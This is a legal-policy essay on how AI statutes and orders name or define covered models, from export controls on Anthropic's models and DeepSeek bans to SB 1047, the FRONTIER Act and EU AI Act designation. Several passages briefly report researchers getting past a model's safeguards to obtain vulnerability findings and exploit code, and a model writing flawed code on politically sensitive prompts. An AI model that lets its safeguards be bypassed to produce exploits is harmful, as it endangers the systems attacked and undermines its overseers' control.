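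Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible. He suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build, say, hacking tools. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replied that the letter named the models but did not mention their answers or any controlled item they might help build. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, so no court has settled the question.

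The government and Anthropic agree that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, giving the government's side, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

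Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check. Spencer Fane also mentions an open letter in which over 80 security industry executives called the danger exaggerated.

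The test weakens the reported reason for the order but does not show that the order was unreasonable. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 has the same parameters. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have led to a much larger one, whereas Haiku 4.5 had no comparable ability for a gap to expose. The government could have made that argument, but its letter gave no details of the danger. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment. He also said that such letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

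Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Mayer Brown points to an alternative in which the department would have identified the technical features that worried it and published them as a control, so that any developer could have compared its own model with them.

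Lutnick eased the order in stages. A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to partners named in an annex. The annex covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then the restriction depended on two lists, one of models and one of exempt users. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still not available to anyone.

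The June 30 letter ended the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, objects that the letter includes no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

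### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

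No published order named GPT-5.6, and the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier may have made one unnecessary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were not concerned with Anthropic alone. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties after its launch. If Sacks is right that officials had first asked Anthropic to act, the difference may have come from how the companies responded. Outsiders cannot check this, because the government published neither request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president with this power could hold back one company's model and approve a model from a rival in which his family had invested.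 It does not allege that this has happened.

### Laws that name DeepSeek and TikTok

A law that names a developer can cover models that the developer has not built yet. Texas's governor banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, soon after it became popular in the United States. Congress followed with the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA), which gave the Defense Department 30 days to start removing "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Contractors may not use it in their work for the department either.

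The word "successor" adds very little, because any later model that DeepSeek develops is already artificial intelligence developed by DeepSeek. The natural reading excludes a model that somebody else builds from one of DeepSeek's, since "developed by" applies to successors too. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove Chinese censorship. A contractor could argue that Perplexity had developed it, and the department could reply that DeepSeek had done most of the work. DeepSeek has trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. The section probably covers that model, although Meta did nearly all of the training.

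Section 1532 also names High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. That makes it hard for DeepSeek to avoid coverage by moving its staff to a sister company.

A second class is defined by a criterion and includes AI companies based in China and certain other countries. The Secretary of Defense only has to "consider" issuing guidance against those that pose a risk. The statute separates the two classes, though Freshfields, a law firm, describes both as "Covered AI". Unless the Secretary has issued that guidance, the section does not stop a contractor from using Moonshot's Kimi models, which are Chinese, like DeepSeek's.

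AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* contains a narrower ban for intelligence agencies, which applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". An agency that downloads DeepSeek's parameters and runs them on its own computers is arguably not using the application. This limit makes sense if the concern is that users' data will go to China, but not if the model itself might be unsafe.

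The best-known American law of this kind is the 2024 statute on TikTok, the video app that the Chinese company ByteDance then controlled. It prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing a "foreign adversary controlled application", and defines that term in two ways. The first names ByteDance and TikTok, along with their subsidiaries and any successor that a foreign adversary controls. On its face, this covers an AI chatbot that ByteDance operates as well as a video app. The second covers any other large platform under foreign adversary control that the President finds to be a significant threat, after a public notice and a report to Congress.

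The TikTok statute has better successor wording than section 1532, because it stops covering a successor that is no longer under foreign control. It also shows that a named company may not face quick enforcement. The ban took effect in January 2025, 270 days after enactment, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. A year after the ban took effect, ByteDance completed a deal that left it with 19.9% of the company that now runs TikTok in the United States, just under the 20% stake that the statute treats as foreign control.

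### What a model's name refers to

A firearm's name refers to a design, and a maker had to change at least the name to get outside California's list. An AI model's name can refer to a file of parameters, those parameters plus safeguards, or a service whose contents change from month to month. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies in June to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because a tool could send work to a restricted model without showing that model's name.

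The June 12 letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately. If it had named only Fable 5, Anthropic could have argued that Mythos 5 was a different model, although the parameters were the same. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the June 30 letter as referring to "the Mythos or Fable models", without version numbers. In an order imposing controls, that wording would also have covered later versions, even harmless ones.

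| What happens | Law names the product | Law names the exact parameters | Law names the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer renames an unchanged model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| The developer trains a new model and keeps the name | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The developer adds a filter | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An outsider fine-tunes an open-weight copy and renames it | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful |
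| A rival trains its own model on the outputs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The developer releases a harmless small model under a new name | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A regulator can identify an exact set of parameters by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. But changing a single parameter changes the code, so anyone could evade a list of fingerprints in seconds. Comparing the parameters themselves works better, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, while models trained separately have very different parameters.

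A model's behaviour can also reveal its origin. In 2024, students at Stanford released Llama3-V, which turned out to be a lightly altered copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Both models could read ancient Chinese characters from a set of bamboo strips that the Chinese team had scanned but never published, and they made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

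Open weights make all of these problems worse. When Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic could switch off its models because they ran on servers it controlled or could reach through its cloud partners. Nobody could have switched off Kimi K2.7, because anyone can keep a copy of its weights. Naming an open-weight model can still keep it out of government offices and large companies, which check what they install.

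### A successor clause

A clause for a law that names models because of a dangerous ability could read as follows:

> (1) A listed model is a model that the Schedule identifies by developer, name and release date. The regulator must keep a copy of the model's parameters if it can obtain one.
>
> (2) A listing also covers:
>
> (a) the same parameters under any other name, with any other safeguards or in any other product;
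>
> (b) any model made by altering those parameters, including by further training, merging or compression; and
>
> (c) any later model from the same developer or its affiliates that matches the listed model on the test named in the Schedule.
>
> (3) The regulator must publish a register of the models that it knows paragraph (2) covers. It must remove a model from the register if the model's maker shows that the model lacks the ability that led to the listing.
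>
> (4) A person other than the developer commits no offence by using a model that is not on the register, unless the person knows that paragraph (2) covers it.

Under paragraph (2)(a), listing Fable 5 would also have covered Mythos 5. Anthropic's new filter would not have ended the listing, because the filter did not change the parameters and someone could remove it. The regulator could still have licensed the filtered version.

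The word "later" in (2)(c) excludes older models that a developer offers in place of a listed one. For example, when Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which the clause would otherwise cover. Paragraph (2)(c) also needs a test for what counts as a successor, since without one every later model would qualify, including a translation tool.

Paragraph (2)(b) deliberately covers a fine-tuned copy even if it performs badly, because a little more training might restore the ability. This burdens hobbyists and small companies that adapt open-weight models, and some of their versions will be harmless. Paragraph (3) gives them a way out of coverage, and paragraph (4) protects a user who doesn't know where a renamed file came from. California's courts similarly let rifle owners rely on the official list.

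The clause does not cover a model that another company trains on a listed model's outputs. That company may not know which model generated its training data, and a capability threshold can cover the new model regardless of its origin. If a law names a developer out of distrust, the drafter should delete the test in (2)(c) so that the law covers every later model. Release from coverage under (3) should then depend on whether the model is safe to use or is now controlled by someone trustworthy.

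### Bills of attainder

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that single out people for punishment without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named government employees whom members of Congress considered subversive. But a law can name someone without punishing them. In 1977 the Court upheld a statute that named Richard Nixon and placed his presidential papers in government custody. Judges ask whether the law's burden resembles a traditional punishment, whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish.

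Three technology companies have made this argument and lost. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the ban was meant to protect government computers and that its burden was not so disproportionate to that aim as to suggest punishment. A federal court in Texas reached a similar result in 2020 on a law that kept equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, out of federal agencies and their contractors but still allowed Huawei to sell to private American customers.

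TikTok had a stronger case, because the 2024 statute could end its whole American business. The D.C. Circuit still rejected the claim, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. It also rejected the company's equal protection claim. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025 against a free speech challenge and found that TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified special treatment.

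A law that keeps DeepSeek off military computers closely resembles the Kaspersky ban. A state law that barred a named AI company from all business because its chief executive had criticised the governor would be much harder to defend in court. A legislature that names a developer should therefore record the risk it found, limit the restrictions to that risk and give the company a way to get off the list. Section 1532 is weak on the last point because only Congress can remove DeepSeek's name, though the Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case.

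### Notice, hearings and the Pentagon's designation

The bill of attainder clause restricts legislatures, so a company that an official names usually has to rely on other protections. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested several of them. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and formal designations followed on March 3.

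The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on the first designation in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The court read it as directed at covert acts and found no reason to suspect Anthropic of one, since the company had argued openly over a contract. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

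The lack of a hearing left a factual mistake uncorrected. The department warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could shut Claude down or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence later showed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department tests before accepting. A short exchange of letters could have corrected the mistake, but the official who wrote the memorandum finished it one business day after Hegseth's public order.

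The court relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Unless there is a genuine emergency, the government must notify such a company before listing it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The second class in section 1532 includes companies on this list, so wrongly listing an AI company could also put it in that class.

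Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The statute in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which gives officials more discretion than "adversary" does. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company was considering further review.

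A power to name companies therefore needs both a narrow definition of the risk and a hearing. The Commerce Department's 90-minute deadline in June left no time for a hearing. The deadline might have been defensible if attackers were about to use the bypass, but even then the department should have offered a hearing in the following days.

### When to use names

Naming a model or developer works best in an emergency and when the concern is who made the model. In an emergency, an official may know that one model is dangerous long before anyone can define the danger. Agencies took about two months to finish the framework under Executive Order 14409, whereas the June letter took effect the same evening.

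But a list of names soon goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter, and an order naming two Claude models could not apply to it. Naming a developer delays the problem but does not prevent it. Section 1532 will cover whatever DeepSeek builds in 2028, but it will not cover a Chinese company that was unknown when Congress voted.

Favouritism is harder to measure. Some unequal treatment is inevitable when officials act on the first danger they hear about, but suspicion of favouritism grows when they give no reasons and already have a quarrel with the company. If officials published their reasons, outsiders could compare the named model with its rivals, as Anthropic did after the fact. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

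A model's training compute and benchmark scores do not show where it comes from. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when the request mentioned Tibet or other subjects sensitive in China. CrowdStrike could not say whether anyone had intended this. A government may reasonably decide not to run such a model on military systems, but a ban on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not cover DeepSeek's models, which used far less.

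Lawmakers who name a developer because they distrust it still need evidence. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left it relying on "trust" alone. Drafters also have to decide which threat the law should address. A law meant to stop a company from passing users' data to a foreign government should name the company's apps and online services. If the concern is hidden flaws in the model, the law should name the developer and cover every copy and fine-tuned version, including those that run on an American server with no internet connection.

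## Combining thresholds, lists and exceptions

A legislature can define covered models by joining several conditions, such as thresholds and lists, with "or", "and" or "unless". Adding a condition with "or" widens the class of covered models, while adding one with "and" narrows it, so changing a conjunction can alter a law's coverage more than changing the number in a threshold.

Suppose regulators have two tests for dangerous models. Each test misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and the tests make their mistakes independently. If the law covers any model that either test flags, it misses only

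0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the dangerous models, but it wrongly covers

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

of the harmless ones. If it covers only models that both tests flag, it wrongly covers 1% of the harmless models and misses 36% of the dangerous ones.

In practice, different tests often misclassify the same models. Thresholds for training compute and parameter count both miss a small model distilled for one dangerous task, so covering models that meet either threshold adds little to using one alone. Pairing a compute threshold with a test of hacking skill works better because the two fail for different reasons.

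Whether a law joins its conditions with "and" or "or" also affects how hard it is to avoid. If a law applies only when several conditions are all met, a company needs to avoid just one and will choose the cheapest. Nvidia, for example, avoided the 2022 chip rule by slowing only the connection between chips. If meeting any one condition is enough for the law to apply, the company has to avoid them all.

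### The two versions of SB 1047

In May 2024, California's SB 1047 covered a model if it met the 10^26 threshold or matched the performance of a model that met it in 2024. The final version, a few months later, replaced the performance test with a $100 million training-cost threshold and required a model to meet both thresholds. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the May text guarded against missing capable low-compute models, while the final text guarded against covering models that were cheap to train.

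The May alternative was narrower than it looks because it depended on the performance people could "reasonably" expect from a given quantity of compute, not on the model's actual scores. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about 1% of the compute, and in January 2025 DeepSeek could have argued that nobody would have expected that from so small a training run. By 2026 that argument would have been much weaker, because other developers had achieved similar results. A drafter who wants to cover surprisingly efficient models should refer to measured performance as well as expected performance.

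The cost condition would also have done less than its supporters and critics might have supposed. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the smallest run that costs $100 million after t years is

(100 ÷ 140) × 1.3^t × 10^26 FLOP.

This figure passes 10^26 after about 15 months and reaches only 2.7 × 10^26 after five years. Over the same five years, the largest training runs would grow about 2,000-fold if they continued to grow 4.6-fold a year, as they have in the past. The condition would have excluded a few models near the threshold and done little to slow the growth in the number covered.

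The $100 million cost threshold was probably useful mainly because it reassured small developers. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but officials could not have lowered the cost threshold. In June 2024, staff of a California State Assembly committee responded to fears about start-ups by stressing that the $100 million figure "cannot be altered except by future legislative action".

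SB 1047 handled fine-tuned copies with two linked terms. Under the June text, a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations was a "covered model derivative", and the duties before release extended to derivatives. With more fine-tuning than that, the copy became a covered model in its own right, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. Because both terms used the same figure, a copy fell under one or the other however much it was fine-tuned. The final text added a $10 million cost condition for fine-tuned copies to count as covered models. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so at the same rate of price decline the condition would have had no effect for more than five years. A drafter who adds such a condition to one of two linked terms has to adjust the other, or cheap but extensive fine-tuning may eventually produce a model that neither term covers.

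### Adding the size of the developer

SB 53, which California enacted the next year, applies its size condition to the company. Any developer of a frontier model must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework. A start-up whose sales rose sharply in January could therefore have almost a year before the heavier duties applied.

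The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has three tiers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public safety framework, annual audit, registration |
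| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and each tier keeps the duties of those below it. Spending is a better guide to danger than revenue, because a company has to spend heavily to train a frontier model but does not have to sell it. Unfortunately, a company must meet both tests to leave the lowest tier. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A company like that could spend all the money on a dangerous model and still be in the lowest tier. Deleting the revenue test from the middle tier would fix this, and a university or small firm would still be far below $1 billion in spending.

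Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), arguing that a law on frontier AI should usually start from the developer rather than the model or its use. They think much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its work: how well it guards its parameters, what it lets unreleased models do internally, and how it decides that a system is safe. A law based on one model's properties may miss this behavior, and those properties change quickly as developers find new training methods. A trigger such as annual spending on AI research would spare small companies and not depend on how a developer divided its compute between models.

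The disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train strengthens the case for adding a spending threshold. Under the state laws, a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could owe no duties if all its models stayed below the compute threshold. If the law instead covered anyone who had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or had spent $1 billion on AI development, the company's spending would be enough to cover it. A revenue test could not replace the spending test, because revenue alone would then bring in any company with sales above $1 billion, including supermarket chains.

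A definition based only on developers leaves out a small company that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars, or a group of volunteers that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's developer-based approach suits duties about security and internal management, because a large organisation can carry them out. But a law that restricts the release of models with a particular ability still has to define those models.

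Companies can also split up to stay under a size limit. Counting affiliates together addresses this when one parent company owns both parts. SB 1047 would also have required courts to disregard corporate formalities when affiliated companies had structured themselves to unreasonably limit or avoid liability. Neither rule clearly covers two independent companies that share a model under contract, where one pays for the training and the other sells the results.

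### From presumption to designation in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines a capability standard, a compute threshold and a power of designation. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so exceeding that threshold is normally sufficient for coverage but not necessary.

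The procedure is in Article 52, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives as it stood on July 27, 2026. It begins with the provider, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run passes 10^25 after

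10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about 14 days. But the company cannot wait until then to start the two-week clock. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large run begins, so the company already knows that it will cross the line.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model should "exceptionally" be exempt from the classification. It can challenge the presumption by trying to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Or it can accept that the model is as capable as those models and argue that its specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The provider has the burden of proof in both cases. It cannot rely on safeguards such as filters, however effective, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that the model still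 presents.

The duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition and end only when the Commission accepts the provider's rebuttal. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. A slow decision therefore costs the provider money, but a dangerous model stays regulated in the meantime.

The presumption may become harder to administer over time. The capability test compares a model with the most capable models at the time, so more and more models above 10^25 FLOP will have a plausible case for rebutting the presumption. The low forecast is that 103 models will be above that threshold at the end of 2028. If providers contested the presumption for half of them, the Commission would have to decide more than 50 technical disputes.

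A model below the threshold can enter the class by designation. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or an estimate of it;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
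- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users; and
- the number of registered end users.

The Annex has no formula for combining these criteria. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for "an overall assessment", so a model can score poorly on several criteria and still qualify. The Commission could designate Kimi K2.5 for its abilities despite its 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It could also designate a mediocre model that millions of Europeans used, because the Act refers to capabilities "or an impact". This flexibility helps the Commission handle unforeseen cases, but it gives developers little advance notice that a model will be designated.

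Designation also fills a gap in the counting rules. The Commission says that a provider must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. A student model trained on a stronger model's answers could therefore stay far below the 10^25 threshold. If the Commission treated the process as distillation, however, its guidelines would add the teacher's compute. The boundary between training on synthetic data and distillation is unclear, because much distillation consists of training on a teacher's answers. The Commission could designate the student based on its test results without deciding which rule applies.

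The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the request is refused, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Six months is a long time when a model is being compared with the best models. Kimi K2.5, for example, fell a year behind the leaders about seven months after its release. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A provider that failed to rebut the compute presumption has no express right to reassessment, although the Commission says its decision may set conditions for a later one.

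### The missing list

The last paragraph of Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, there was no sign of such a list or of a decision designating a particular model. The Commission's page on Article 52 includes the duty but links to no list, and its answers to common questions and its two enforcement notices name no model. This does not rule out an unpublished decision. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, and a company that keeps its compute figures secret might object even to its model being named, since a listing would suggest that training had passed 10^25 FLOP.

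The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published in early August, reports that the 60-member scientific panel, which provides one route to designation, had only recently held its first meeting, two years after the Act came into force. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use formal powers if the discussions are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

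The AI Office evidently has its own view of which providers belong in the class. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and put extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk. The lack of a public list mostly affects everyone else. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), outside researchers tried to work out the legal status of two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol, and concluded that both had systemic risk because they were large, advanced and among the leading models. That conclusion is a reasonable guess but not a designation, and the same is true of any unofficial list based on compute estimates.

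### Exceptions, and exceptions to them

A drafter can use an exception to remove some models from a class that a threshold has created, and may then need a second exception to put some of them back. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documents for the authorities, supplying documents to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must make the model's parameters public and not charge for the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. This is sensible because open release makes harmless models easier to study but also prevents a provider from recalling a dangerous one.

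An exemption for existing products can last longer than its drafters expected. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that one provider makes from the same large pretraining run as the same model. It chose this rule to avoid arguing over every small update, and it admits that a version released now under a new name may still have the 2027 deadline. A developer could therefore get two extra years by improving an old base model instead of training a new one. Only the developer may know whether it has done so, because that depends on unpublished training details.

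The American gun ban had a similar exemption for weapons that people already owned. Unlike a rifle, an AI model can become more powerful after the cut-off date, so a drafter can end the exemption once the provider has added a set amount of training, or once a new version scores well above the one that was on the market at that date.

### The Digital Services and Digital Markets Acts

The EU has combined a threshold with designation before. The Digital Services Act of 2022 puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These duties start four months after the Commission designates a service as meeting the threshold. The Commission keeps a public list of designated services, which started with 19 names in April 2023.

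Platforms report their own user numbers, so the Commission needs a way to challenge them. Pornhub reported 33 million monthly users in 2023, but the Commission did its own analysis and designated it anyway. The Commission can also remove a designation, as it did in 2025 for Stripchat, another pornography site, after its user numbers had stayed below the threshold for a year.

Much of the litigation has been about how to count users. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million saw goods from outside sellers, the part of its business that made it a platform. The EU's General Court rejected the claim in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had seen those goods. A week later, Meta and TikTok won a case over the fees that designated platforms pay for their supervision. The court held that the Commission should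 have set its method for counting users in a more formal kind of legislation. An AI law that leaves the method of counting operations to informal guidelines may face the same objection once money depends on the count.

The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, is closer to the AI Act because companies can contest the presumption that they are covered, and officials can designate companies that fall below the thresholds. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It must generally meet these thresholds for three years.

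Some rebuttals succeeded. In February 2024, after a five-month investigation, the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service were not important gateways, although they met the numerical thresholds. The companies had no gatekeeper duties for those services while they waited. The AI Act makes the provider comply during the wait, which is safer for the public but harder on a provider whose rebuttal later succeeds. ByteDance contested its designation for TikTok and lost in the General Court in July 2024, eight months after it sued.

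The Commission designated Apple's tablet software, iPadOS, in April 2024, even though it had slightly fewer than the required 45 million end users. iPadOS exceeded the business-user threshold elevenfold, and an investigation opened in September 2023 had found that users and businesses were locked in. After the designation, Apple had six months to comply, so the whole process took over a year. That was tolerable for tablet software, whose market position changes slowly, but it would be too slow for most AI models.

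Apple had also argued that Safari was three different browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was big enough to meet the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one service, and the Act forbids companies to divide a service to stay under the thresholds. An AI developer could try the same thing by giving each customer a slightly different version of a model and counting each version's users separately.

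### MetLife's case

American financial regulators had a broader power to designate companies, and they lost an important case over how they used it. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. In 2012 the council published a filter that selected companies for review if they had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other tests, such as having $20 billion in debt. The council then decided case by case whether to designate them.

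The insurer MetLife reached the final stage of review in July 2013, and the council designated it in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, set the designation aside on three grounds. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but had then assumed the distress without admitting the change. It had also assumed large losses to other firms without properly estimating them, and it had refused to consider what regulation would cost MetLife.

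The designation had taken 17 months to make and lasted 15 months. The other three designated companies persuaded the council to release them, and by October 2018 none remained designated. GE Capital's release looks like a success for the law, because the company had sold most of its assets and become much less of a threat. The MetLife ruling applies more directly to AI, because an official who names a model for what it might do will rarely be able to estimate the probability of a disaster. If the legislature wants a designation to stand without such an estimate, the statute should say that a model's demonstrated ability is enough, and should state whether the official must weigh the developer's costs.

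The FRONTIER Act bill is meant to speed up decisions by making them temporary. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. The order would have to state what the developer must do to end it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. Anthropic received none of these safeguards with the June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

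However, the bill makes the emergency section the exclusive federal route for restricting a "frontier model" on such grounds, and it still defines that term as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not use the emergency power against a dangerous model below that threshold, and the exclusivity clause would not protect that model's developer from another letter under the export laws. The drafters could solve both problems by letting the emergency section cover any foundation model that meets the risk test, whatever its training compute.

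### Listing the look-alikes

Wildlife law can extend a list to species that are not themselves in danger. Under CITES, the main treaty on trade in endangered species, countries can list a species in Appendix II because trade may threaten it, or because trade in it has to be controlled to protect another listed species. Countries usually use the second ground when a customs officer could not tell the two species' products apart.

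For example, an inspector who opens a crate of dried shark fins often cannot identify the species. In November 2022 the member countries voted to list the remaining requiem sharks, a family that includes the blue shark. The proposal included 19 species because of their condition and 35 others because they look similar. The rule took effect a year later. Exporters of a look-alike now need a permit even if the species is plentiful, but smugglers can no longer get a protected fin through customs by labelling it as another shark species.

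Officials name the look-alikes in advance, so a trader can check the list, whereas a drug seller may have to wait for a jury to decide what is "substantially similar". Listing look-alikes is deliberately over-inclusive, and countries do not always accept that. In 2025 they rejected a proposal to list all the freshwater eels not already listed. Supporters wanted the listing partly because officers cannot easily tell young eels of different species apart.

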